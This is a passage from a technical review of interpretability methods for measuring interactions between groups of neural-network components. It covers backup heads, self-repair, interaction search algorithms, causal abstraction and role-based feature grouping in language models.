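| The sum, capped at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 (redundant) |
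| Only the amount above 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (complementary) |
| The sum unchanged | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 (additive) |

Clustering by correlation would put A and B in the same group in all three cases, and the −1 or 1 would become part of the group's main effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues make the related point that changing the unit of analysis to remove interaction effects in activation patching fails in predictable ways.

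Components clustered because they fire together may not even help with the task. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, adapted the Ising clustering of Bhalla and colleagues to attention heads, then tested whether ablating each cluster did more damage than ablating matched random sets of heads. The clusters passed this test in two ordinary models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B. In OLMoE-1B-7B, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, the clustering signal was 3.05 standard deviations above that of random groupings, yet ablating the cluster improved the model's predictions. Xu concludes that a cluster is only a candidate circuit until ablation confirms it. The test ablates one cluster at a time, so a cluster that passes may still not interact with any other.

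### Backup heads and self-repair

A backup that stays inactive until another component fails would be the worst case for clustering by activity, because the two would never be active together in a normal run. Gong and colleagues prove that such a backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in its activation, gradient and the effect of ablating it alone.

The backup heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) task are the best-known example, but they are less dormant than their name suggests. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, discovered them by knocking out all the name movers at once to check that they had not missed any. Of the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the knockout, four had already behaved much like name movers before it, two had copied both names equally, and two had favored the name that the model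 should avoid.

Gong and colleagues found a similar pattern in the activations. They ranked heads by how closely their output strength tracked that of the name movers in normal runs. This ranking separated the backups from other heads with an area under the ROC curve of 0.93, almost as good as the 0.941 from ablation. A correlation-based clustering might therefore put backups and name movers in the same group and hide their redundancy. Depth explains part of this result, since all eight backups are in layers 9 to 11. Among heads in those layers, correlation scored only 0.776, while ablation scored 0.909.

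The eight backups also account for only part of the compensation. The table shows how much different heads contributed directly to the margin before and after Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers.

| Heads | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups' contribution rose by 1.11 and the other heads' by 1.16, so a cluster containing exactly the eight documented backups would miss about half of the compensation.

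Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in several model families and sizes on ordinary training text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. They identified two mechanisms that contribute to it. One is the final normalization step, which rescales the residual stream, so removing one component can make the others count for more. The other is a small set of neurons that normally counteract a head and do so less when it is removed. Normalization can create weak interactions between almost any two groups, so an exact zero is unlikely. But normalization doesn't explain the IOI backups. When Gong and colleagues froze the scaling at its normal values, their method separated the backups even better, at 0.983.

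Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is mostly the release of an opposition that was there all along. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of ablating these neurons, the researchers adjusted their signal by degrees, from its normal value (a dose of 1) through neutral (0) to the value for the opposite answer (−1). They then measured how much each later component supported the correct verdict. A backup that switches on only in an emergency should stay flat at first and then rise. Instead, the contributions followed straight lines:

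contribution = baseline + slope × dose

The slope is close to an interaction, because it measures how much one component's effect changes with another's signal. It was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 components. Of these, 52 had negative slopes, meaning they supported the verdict more, or opposed it less, as the main signal weakened. The researchers call these components counterweights. In GPT-2's IOI task, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted a line, and all seven were counterweights.

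If a component opposes the main signal in normal runs, a clustering method that uses the sign of each component's effect on the output can separate it from the components that carry that signal, and their interaction will appear between groups. A method based on the absolute correlation of activations may merge them. However, the results don't rule out true switches, because Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 components for promoting or suppressing words related to truth, and three of the IOI heads did not fit. The results also show that zero and mean ablation correspond to different doses on different prompts, which helps explain why the size of an interaction depends on the ablation baseline.

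Testing whole groups can miss interactions that cut across them. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues knocked out the same heads in the full model and in their 26-head circuit running alone, then compared the margins. The margins differed by 0.46 without any knockout, and they stayed close when the researchers knocked out random sets or whole groups, such as all the name movers. But a search that built up sets one head at a time found some for which the margins differed by as much as 3.09. The change in this difference is the interaction between the knocked-out set and everything outside the circuit. For the set with the largest difference, the interaction was at least 3.09 − 0.46 = 2.63 in size, compared with the full model's margin of 3.56. The sets the search found usually mixed heads from several groups, so knocking out one group at a time had missed these interactions.

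### Groups built from measured interactions

If similarity is an unreliable guide, a researcher could measure interactions first and use them to form the groups. Agglomerative contextual decomposition, from *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (2018), does this for a network's inputs. It starts with single words or image regions and estimates how much each interacts with its neighbors. It repeatedly adds the groups with the highest or nearly highest scores to a tree and extends them by one neighbor at a time. The algorithm would work with any score for groups, so it could also use ablation scores for heads. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) describes a test in which 11 people tried to pick the more accurate of two models by looking at explanations of both. On ImageNet photographs, they beat chance only with this method. This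 result suggests the trees are informative, but the test didn't check whether their groups capture the right interactions.

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) presents Archipelago, which detects which inputs interact, collects them into sets, and then scores each set by v(set) − v(nothing). This score measures the set's whole effect rather than its interaction. Two inputs that independently add 2 and 3 would score 5 as a set, although their interaction is zero. *H-Sets* (2026) uses second derivatives to look for interacting sets in image classifiers, so it has the same limitation as the Hessian measure described earlier.

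Forming groups from interactions and then testing whether the groups interact is circular. In the cancellation example, grouping by interaction could put a1 with b1 and a2 with b2. The new groups have main effects of 5 and −1 and an interaction of zero. Unlike the earlier zero, this one doesn't come from cancellation, because no interaction crosses the boundary between the groups. But it isn't evidence that the network consists of independent modules, since the grouping is designed to avoid interactions between groups.

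Random measurement error could also lead the method to merge components that don't interact. If none of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 components interacted, but each measurement had random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest measured interaction would still be about 0.47, and the method would merge that pair first. Testing on held-out prompts would expose such errors. The amount of computation is harder to reduce, because the method measures every pair, which clustering was supposed to make unnecessary.

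A better way to prevent cancellation would be to group components that interact similarly with the rest of the network, whether or not they interact with each other. In the example, a1 and a2 would go into different groups because a1 has a positive interaction with B and a2 has a negative one. Measuring each of 1,000 components against 50 provisional groups takes about 51,000 runs, a tenth of the number needed to measure every pair. This would reduce cancellation but not eliminate it, because positive and negative terms could still cancel within a provisional group.

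### Searching for interactions without groups

Another approach keeps the components separate and assumes that only a few interactions matter. Some evidence supports this assumption. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) reports that in earlier experiments, only a few dividends among a network's inputs were large, and different examples from the same category shared many of them.

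Estimating dividends directly is difficult because errors accumulate. The dividend of five components adds and subtracts 32 scores, so if the scores have independent errors of equal size, the dividend's error is 5.7 times as large. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a Fourier transform, in which each coefficient describes how the score changes with whether the number of masked inputs in a subset is odd or even. These coefficients are less sensitive to noise, and a researcher can convert them into dividends or Shapley values afterward.

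SPEX chooses its masks with an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages sent over noisy channels. Each important interaction leaves a pattern in the model's outputs, and the algorithm decodes the pattern to identify the inputs involved, without listing every candidate interaction. With the settings in the paper, it needs about 3,840 × log₂(n) model runs for n inputs. In one question with 128 sentences of background text, its top three-way interaction consisted of the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. The method can fail if many interactions matter, and it can't adjust its masks as results come in.

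ProxySPEX, the later method from Butler and colleagues that fits decision trees to randomly masked runs, needs about a tenth as many runs to explain inputs equally accurately. It relies on the smaller subsets of a top interaction also being top interactions. In two tests on inputs, this was true of more than 80% of the subsets one element smaller than a top interaction. It is true of none in the odd-number example above, so the method could struggle with cases like that.

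The table compares these searches with two that work on small or fixed sets of heads.

| Source | Units | Model | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Up to about 1,000 words or sentences | DistilBERT, Llama-3.2-3B | About 38,000 for 1,000 inputs | Up to 20% better at reproducing outputs than single-input scores |
| Butler and colleagues | 96 heads in three layers | Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 | Higher accuracy after pruning heads than a method without interactions |
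| Gong and colleagues | 141 heads against three name movers | GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) | 283 | Backups separated at 0.941 |
| *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* | All subsets of 10 heads | GPT-2 small | 1,024 | Every interaction among the 10 heads |

Measuring every pair among 96 heads would take 4,657 runs, slightly fewer than ProxySPEX used. With the extra runs, ProxySPEX can also find interactions among more than two heads and test heads in varied contexts, since each random mask leaves a different set of heads intact. Butler and colleagues tested early, middle and late groups of three layers and found that interactions, especially those within a layer, accounted for more of the effect in later layers. But searching three layers at a time misses interactions between heads in layers farther apart. In GPT-2, a search of layers 9 to 11 would include the name movers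 and their backups but not the heads in layers 7 and 8 that direct the name movers' attention away from the wrong name.

Measuring larger interactions may not always add much. Gong and colleagues tested each candidate against each name mover separately, which took 567 runs and separated the backups with a score of 0.927. Ablating all three name movers together, which also includes the larger interactions, took half as many runs and raised the score only to 0.941.

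### NeurFlow's links between groups

In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) cluster neurons and then score the links ("functional interactions") between groups. They study two image classifiers, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. For each neuron they want to explain, they find the 50 image patches that activate it most and select the 16 neurons in the previous layer that contribute most to those activations. They cluster the selected neurons by the visual features these neurons respond to. They score the link between two groups in neighboring layers by summing the contributions that neurons in the earlier group make to neurons in the later one.

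These links measure influence rather than non-additive interaction. The contributions come from integrated gradients, a method that scales activations up from zero and adds up the gradients along the way. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1. If a later neuron multiplies them, its output is 1 only when both are intact, so their interaction is 1. If it averages them, their interaction is 0. Standard integrated gradients scales both neurons together and gives each a contribution of 1/2 in both cases, so links built from these contributions can't show whether the neurons interact.

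Cao and colleagues checked the scores by knocking out neurons and counting how many of the later neuron's 50 patches changed. For single neurons, the correlation between the score and this count was above 0.6 in both classifiers. The correlation fell as they knocked out larger sets of up to 50 neurons. Interactions could cause this decline, but so could the fact that the count can't exceed 50.

Their study of the class "bee" comes closer to an interaction test. They found one group of neurons for flower petals and another for green backgrounds, and masking either group sharply changed the classifier's mistaken "bee" predictions. To compute a second difference, they would also have needed the score with both groups masked. The groups would also need to have no neurons in common, but NeurFlow can place a neuron in several groups. If a shared neuron adds 1 independently of all the others, the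 formula adds its contribution once, in v(A and B), and subtracts it twice, in v(A) and v(B). The result is −1, which wrongly suggests redundancy.

### A coarse test followed by splits

A practical design measures interactions between groups to keep the number of measurements low, and also checks for interactions the groups hide. The following steps use the earlier example of 1,000 components in 50 groups of 20.

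1. Form the groups on one set of prompts and make all the measurements below on another. Use the same prompts and replacement values for all four scores in each interaction, so that random variation largely cancels.
2. Measure all 1,225 interactions between groups twice, once with the other groups ablated and once with them intact. This takes 2,552 runs. A large difference between the two results points to interactions that involve a third group.
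3. Choose the 20 pairs of groups with the largest interactions, plus 40 at random from the remaining 1,205.
4. Divide every group into random halves, and measure the four interactions between the halves of each chosen pair. Repeat with two more random divisions. In both contexts, this takes another 2,040 runs.
5. Keep splitting the pairs that show large interactions until the responsible components are clear, then confirm the result on new prompts.

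The random sample in step 3 is essential because splitting only the strongest pairs would never split groups whose effects cancel. A partition explainer that runs out of budget has the same weakness. In the cancellation example, with groups of 20, one random division has a 78% chance of separating a1 from a2 or b1 from b2. Three divisions raise the chance to 99%.

Step 4 also lets the researcher calculate the interaction between the two halves of each group with almost no extra computation, because the scores for the whole group and each half are already available. A strongly negative value means that the group contains redundant components, such as name movers and their backups. If the four interactions between the halves of two groups don't add up to the interaction between the whole groups, the difference comes from interactions among three or more components that include members of both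 halves of at least one group.

The first four steps take about 4,600 runs, less than 1% of a full survey of pairs, but they can miss hidden interactions. If none of the 40 randomly chosen pairs shows one, as many as 7% of the remaining pairs of groups, or more than 80, could still plausibly have one. Sampling 100 pairs instead would lower that limit to about 3% and add 1,440 runs.

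## Should groups match functional roles, and how can that be tested?

Splitting a group at random can reveal interactions inside it, but not what the group does. Many researchers want each group to have a functional role, such as "name mover" or "Texas". They could then interpret an interaction between two groups as an interaction between two steps of the model's computation.

### Three meanings of "role"

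A component's role can mean what activates it, what it changes downstream, or what concept a person sees in it. In an attribution graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Birardi and Paulo found a feature that peaked on the word "is", as if it detected that word. On other prompts it also fired on "the" and "as", most strongly just before "capital", and they named it "Say (capital)". This feature belongs with other features for function words if we group by what activates it, but with features that raise the probability of "capital" if we group by what it seems to promote.

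*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* makes a similar distinction in its instructions to a language model. Input features respond to a word or category, output features promote one, and abstract features do neither cleanly. The model must keep "Texas" and "say Texas" in separate groups. The model assigns these names from sample texts and the words each feature promotes, without ablating anything, so a name such as "say Texas" is only a hypothesis about what the feature does on a particular prompt.

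### The case for and against matching roles

The practical argument for role-based groups is that people can understand them, which is why researchers may spend one to two hours sorting a single attribution graph into supernodes by hand. Roles also let researchers make predictions. If a group represents "Texas", replacing it with the group for "California" should change the answer from Austin to Sacramento. An interaction between "Texas" and "capital" also suggests what to expect for other states, which researchers couldn't predict from an interaction between clusters identified only as 7 and 12.

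One argument against matching groups to functional roles is that roles vary by prompt. Birardi and Paulo compared features that appeared in the graphs for two US states. They put 76.6% of these features in the same supernode both times and 16.2% in a different one that suited the new prompt. The other 7.3% went to unrelated supernodes. Fifteen features were in "Say (Austin)" for a prompt about Dallas and in "Say (Sacramento)" for one about Oakland. These features probably help the model name a capital, or an answer in general, and the label "Austin" makes them sound more specific than they are.

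Labels can also impose structure on the data. Birardi and Paulo's method uses fixed thresholds to sort features into four types of role. When they clustered about 8,000 features on the same measurements without those thresholds, three ways of choosing the number of clusters gave 8, 10 and 13. The four types are therefore coarser than the patterns in the data, though they are not arbitrary, since moving any main threshold by 10% changed at most 1.5% of the labels.

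Grouping by role also tends to put redundant components together, which hides their interactions.

### When a group can stand for one variable

The theory of causal abstraction makes the question more precise by defining when a simple causal model, such as "city determines state, and state determines capital", correctly describes a more detailed system, such as a network. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern defined constructive abstraction, in which every variable of the simple model corresponds to its own cluster of detailed variables. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied the idea to neural networks.

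The condition that matters most for clustering comes from Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*. A researcher has to decide which components belong to a group and also which of the group's internal states get the same label. The abstract invariance condition requires that states with the same label have the same downstream effect, as described by the labels of the groups downstream. In symbols, let τ turn detailed states into labels, let f_C compute the state of cluster C, and let u stand for all background factors. Then for every cluster C and every u:

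if τ(state 1) = τ(state 2), then τ(f_C(state 1, u)) = τ(f_C(state 2, u))

Xia and Bareinboim prove that a simple model can match the detailed one on all observations, interventions and counterfactuals if and only if the detailed model, or an equivalent one, meets this condition.

One example is a simplified model with two kinds of cholesterol. In this model, LDL causes heart disease unless HDL is also present, and 10% of outcomes flip at random.

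| HDL | LDL | Chance of heart disease | Sum | LDL minus HDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 2 | 0 |

Total cholesterol fails the condition because a sum of 1 covers one state with a 10% risk and another with a 90% risk. The difference between the two variables meets it because the two states labeled 0 have the same risk. Both measures use the same two variables, so whether a group can act as one variable depends on both which variables it contains and how they are combined. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) describes the failure of measures like the total as a loss of information from clustering too many values together.

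A sum is sometimes the right label, as in the political advertising example from *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025). If the ads affect everyone in a group of voters equally, a model can keep only the group's total number of votes, since every vote counts the same.

Measuring an interaction uses only two states of each group, intact and ablated. If intact components keep their original activations, each label covers a single state on a given prompt, so the condition always holds and the interaction is well defined for any group, however badly chosen. The condition matters when a researcher treats the group as a variable with other possible values.

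In the earlier example of cancellation, a1 has an interaction of +3 with b1, and a2 has one of −3 with b2. If we label each state of group A by how many of its members are intact, the state with only a1 intact and the state with only a2 intact both get the label 1. With group B intact, however, the first state scores 6 and the second scores 0, so the count is not enough to describe A. Splitting groups into random halves is therefore also a partial test of whether a group can act as one variable.

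Xia and Bareinboim also require that clusters not overlap and that no two clusters feed into each other. The second requirement is hard to meet when groups span layers. If one group has heads in layers 9 and 11, and another has a layer 10 head that reads from the layer 9 head and writes to the layer 11 head, each group feeds into the other and the two do not fit into any simple causal order.

### Early tests against random groups

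Researchers were comparing clusters with matched random groups before the current work on language models. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) clustered neurons in image classifiers by the weights connecting them or by how closely their activations tracked each other. They then divided each cluster by layer and compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

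A group counted as important if removing it reduced accuracy. An unusually large number of groups were highly important, but the typical group often was not. On a scale where 1 means equal to random groups on average and 2 is the maximum, weight-based groups scored 1.21 in VGG-16, a large classifier, and 0.68 in a smaller network of the same family. In most of the networks, a single image could activate a whole group more strongly than it could a random group, which suggests that the group's members responded to related features. But the groups did not specialize in particular classes, such as "dog" or "truck".

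A low importance score is hard to interpret because redundant groups can look unimportant. Hod and colleagues based the measure on an ideal network in which each subtask has only one group of neurons. They note that their method doesn't identify relationships between groups.

### How probe prompting forms groups

Birardi and Paulo's method, probe prompting, infers a feature's role from how it responds to several related prompts. They used cross-layer transcoder features from Gemma-2-2B and followed these steps:

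1. Rank the features in an attribution graph by influence on the output, and keep enough to cover 95% of the total.
2. Have a language model pick out the main concepts and write four or five probe prompts about them, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas".
3. Run the probes and record where each feature peaks, how consistent the peaks are, and how widely it fires.
4. Use fixed rules to assign a type. Dictionary features peak on the same word every time, and concept features on several related words. Relationship features fire diffusely. "Say X" features peak on function words, from layer 7 onward.
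5. Name each feature after a content word. For "say X" features, this is the nearest suitable word within seven tokens of the peak.
6. Merge features that have the same type and name, and leave out any whose type or name is not stable across at least 60% of the probes.

The method grouped 458 of the Dallas graph's 1,182 features into eight supernodes: capital, state, Texas, Dallas, Austin, Say (capital), Say (Texas) and Say (Austin). These supernodes carried 53% of the influence flowing from input to output. A public version made by hand had 21 features in five supernodes and carried 30%.

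### Testing the groups by swapping concepts

To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model answer a different question. For a swap from Texas to California, they reversed and doubled the contributions of the Texas features, amplified the California features, and checked whether the model named Sacramento. With 50 states, there are 2,450 possible swaps. They also ran swaps on book authors, company founders and painters' first names.

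The experiment used two controls. One was a random set of features from outside the concept groups, with as many features in each layer as the groups had. The other was a set of the graph's most influential features, just large enough to match the groups' total influence. The table shows how often the swap succeeded.

| Domain | Swaps | Groups | Random sets | Sets matched on influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
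| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The influence-matched figure for painters covers only 56 swaps, and that difference could be due to chance.

The 72.8% is the share of swaps for which at least one of many attempts worked. Each state prompt has three concepts (the city, the state and the capital), which gives seven combinations to change. Changing all three with an amplification of 20 succeeded in 31.4% of swaps. Changing the state and capital, the best single combination, succeeded in 43.6%. Choosing the best combination separately for each swap raised this to 69.8%, and searching for a better amplification raised it to 72.8%. A researcher who had to choose one intervention in advance should expect a success rate closer to 43.6%.

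The controls had fewer chances to succeed. Birardi and Paulo searched over amplification for both controls, but they tried only three random sets and one influence-matched set per swap, so neither control had seven combinations to choose from. This is unlikely to explain the gap, because the paper gives two success rates for random sets at the fixed setting, 0.2% and 4.6%, and both are far below 31.4%. The higher figure must use a different count, since the best of several attempts can't do worse than the average attempt.

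The failures show where labels were wrong or too broad. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, amplifying the "company" group made the model continue with "Rift", an Oculus product, instead of the founder's name. In a swap to Kansas, the model named Hutchinson instead of Topeka, so the group may represent Kansas cities in general. The painter prompts had additional problems. First names such as Claude and Pablo have many other associations, the painter and first-name groups overlap, and 17% of the graph's nodes were error terms that the method could not group.

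The controls also show that removing an answer is much easier than replacing it. In the state swaps, at the fixed setting, the original answer disappeared in 92.8% of cases with the concept groups and 83.4% with random sets. In the other three domains, random sets removed the original answer more often than the concept groups did. Interaction measurements usually rely on ablation alone, but a large drop after ablating a group is weak evidence that the group has the role in its label.

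### Interactions between role-based groups

The swaps come close to measuring interactions because the target answer is the same whether the researchers change one concept or two. In the experiments on coactivation modules, each steering condition had a different correct answer. The missing fourth score is how often the unmodified model gives the target answer, which should be close to zero. If we treat it as zero, the interaction is the success rate for changing both concepts minus the success rates for changing each one alone. All these rates are for an amplification of 20.

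| Domain | Concepts | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | State, capital | 24.1% | 19.8% | 43.6% | −0.3 |
| State capitals | City, state | 8.3% | 24.1% | 15.8% | −16.6 |
| Authors | Book, author | 63.3% | 10.0% | 66.7% | −6.6 |
| Authors | Character, book | 8.9% | 63.3% | 15.6% | −56.6 |
| Founders | Company, founder | 9.1% | 16.7% | 34.1% | +8.3 |

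The largest interaction comes from adding the character named in the prompt. Birardi and Paulo suggest that character features represent what the model reads, while book and author features represent what it should produce. But adding a concept also amplifies more features, and an amplification of 20 was often too strong. Most successful searches ended near 2.4 or 6.9. The −56.6 may therefore reflect general disruption rather than a specific conflict between character and book. The −0.3 does not show that state and capital are independent, because a success rate averages over many swaps, and positive and negative interactions could cancel.

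### Comparing human-made and automatic groups

Only the Dallas graph had groups made by hand, so Birardi and Paulo compared those with the automatic groups on swaps from the other 49 states to Texas. They always used the automatic groups to suppress the original state and changed only the groups they amplified. Swaps succeeded for 40 states with the automatic groups, 38 with the human-made groups, and six when the 100 most influential features were amplified together.

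An average swap amplified 96.5 features with the automatic groups and only four with the human-made ones. Both groups might reasonably be labeled "Texas", and steering gives almost no reason to prefer either, but they could give very different interaction values. If the four features have backups among the other 92, ablating only the four would leave the backups intact, and the redundancy would appear as an interaction between the group and the rest of the model. Ablating the larger group would remove the backups too, so the redundancy would be counted in the group's main effect.

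*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes how changing some detailed variables may only partially intervene on an abstract variable that combines many of them. Four features may be enough to push the answer toward Austin without including everything the model uses to represent Texas.

### Groups made by a language model

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses a simpler method, in which a language model, GPT-5 mini, writes a short description of each feature and sorts the descriptions into groups. It starts with the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges or removes groups. This costs about five cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one. The method does not use a feature's layer, its position in the prompt or its connections to other features.

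The researchers tested the method on 100 questions about the capital of the state or country containing a given city. In 97, it produced a group for the intermediate concept, such as Texas. In two of the other three, it missed relevant features that were in the graph, and in the third the graph contained none. Setting the intermediate group to zero generally lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling it raised the probability. Each intervention changed only one group.

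The researchers also compared the groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs. In the feature test, a language model was given a description of a group and had to pick which one of ten features belonged to that group. In the text test, it had to pick the five passages out of ten that activated the group's features.

| Groups | Feature test | Text test | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
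| Language model, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Language model, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Chance | 10% | 50% | – |

The language model's lead on the feature test is probably inflated, because it formed the groups by comparing descriptions and the test also has a language model match descriptions. The wrong answer options also came from features that the method had left ungrouped, often because they seemed irrelevant. On the text test, which uses the passages themselves, the two kinds of groups did about equally well.

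Groups can score well on these tests without matching the steps of a computation, because their members may share something else. Earlier research found that language models add numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the result. When the researchers ran their method on about 200 addition problems, only 12 of the 1,885 group names described any arithmetic mechanism. Most named surface features, such as particular digits or the plus sign. Yet in a sample of 20 of the resulting graphs, the groups scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test.

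The choice of component also affects how many components receive a role. On the capital questions, the method grouped 60.2% of transcoder features but only 21.6% of the model's original neurons. This may be because many neurons don't match a clear concept. The comparison also included about 148 neurons per graph but only 45 features, so more of the neurons may have been weak or irrelevant. The method still grouped slightly more neurons (32) than features (27) per graph. With either type of component, an interaction study must specify whether the ungrouped components stay intact, since they may serve as backups for the groups.

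### Testing whether a group is the right unit

The causal-abstraction condition requires that different internal states with the same label have the same effect. Readable labels and successful steering don't test this. Readable labels show that a group's members resemble one another, and successful steering shows that changing those members can produce a certain answer.

Activation patching could test this more directly. Suppose the group is thought to represent "Texas" in the question about Dallas. A researcher could replace the group's activations with those from the same question about Houston. If the group carries only the state, the logit margin for "Austin" should stay about the same. Using activations from the question about Oakland instead should change the answer to "Sacramento". Steering experiments usually omit the Houston test. If the margin changes in that test, the group carries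 something besides the state, such as the city, which could be the source of an interaction.

For interaction measurements, the researcher should repeat the Houston test with the other group, "capital", ablated. If the replacement has no effect when the "capital" group is intact but a large effect when it is ablated, the interaction between the groups depends on which city the prompt mentions. Reporting it as an interaction between "Texas" and "capital" would then be misleading.

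Matched random controls are also useful for evaluating the interaction itself. A researcher could replace each group with random sets that have the same number of features in each layer, and with sets matched on influence, and then calculate the same second difference. The model's final normalization can make almost any two groups interact weakly, so an interaction is informative only if it clearly differs from those of the controls. Passing all these tests would not show that the grouping is unique, because a larger or smaller group might pass them too.

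### Overlapping groups as an alternative

Most clustering methods put each component in exactly one group, but a component may have several roles. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of sparse-autoencoder features that correspond to 17 categories, mostly parts of speech such as noun and verb. They used layer 30 of LLaMA-3-8B and English text in which every word was labeled with its correct category. For each category, they trained a simple classifier and ranked features by how strongly they indicated that category. They then took just enough features from the top of the ranking that 95% of the category's words activated at least one of them.

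The groups contained 498 features, 12% of which belonged to two or more groups. A classifier that used only these features was about as accurate as one that used all the model's features. On new text, the groups still fired on nearly all words of their own category, but often fired on other words too. The researchers' measure of distinctiveness averaged 0.27, where 1 means no other group fires on a category's words. At that level, a typical word activates two or three groups besides its own. Some of this overlap makes sense, since "drink" can be a noun or a verb. Bondielli and colleagues caution that their evidence is predictive, not causal, so the model may not use these features to process grammar.

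Causal abstraction can also allow some overlap. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* discusses strong abstraction, a looser version of Beckers and Halpern's idea that does not require a separate cluster for each high-level variable. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under minor conditions, every strong abstraction would also fit the stricter definition, but the paper gives counterexamples.

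Overlapping groups need a different interaction formula, because the usual one gives a false interaction of −1 for a shared neuron that adds 1 to the score, as in the NeurFlow example. The remedy is to replace the score with everything ablated by the score with only the shared components intact:

v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(shared)

In the example, this gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. The formula measures the interaction between the non-overlapping parts of A and B, with the shared components intact in all four runs. To include the shared components' interactions, a researcher can treat them as a third group and measure the interactions among the three parts. With many overlapping groups, this can produce many small parts, which would cancel much of the reduction in runs that made grouping worthwhile.
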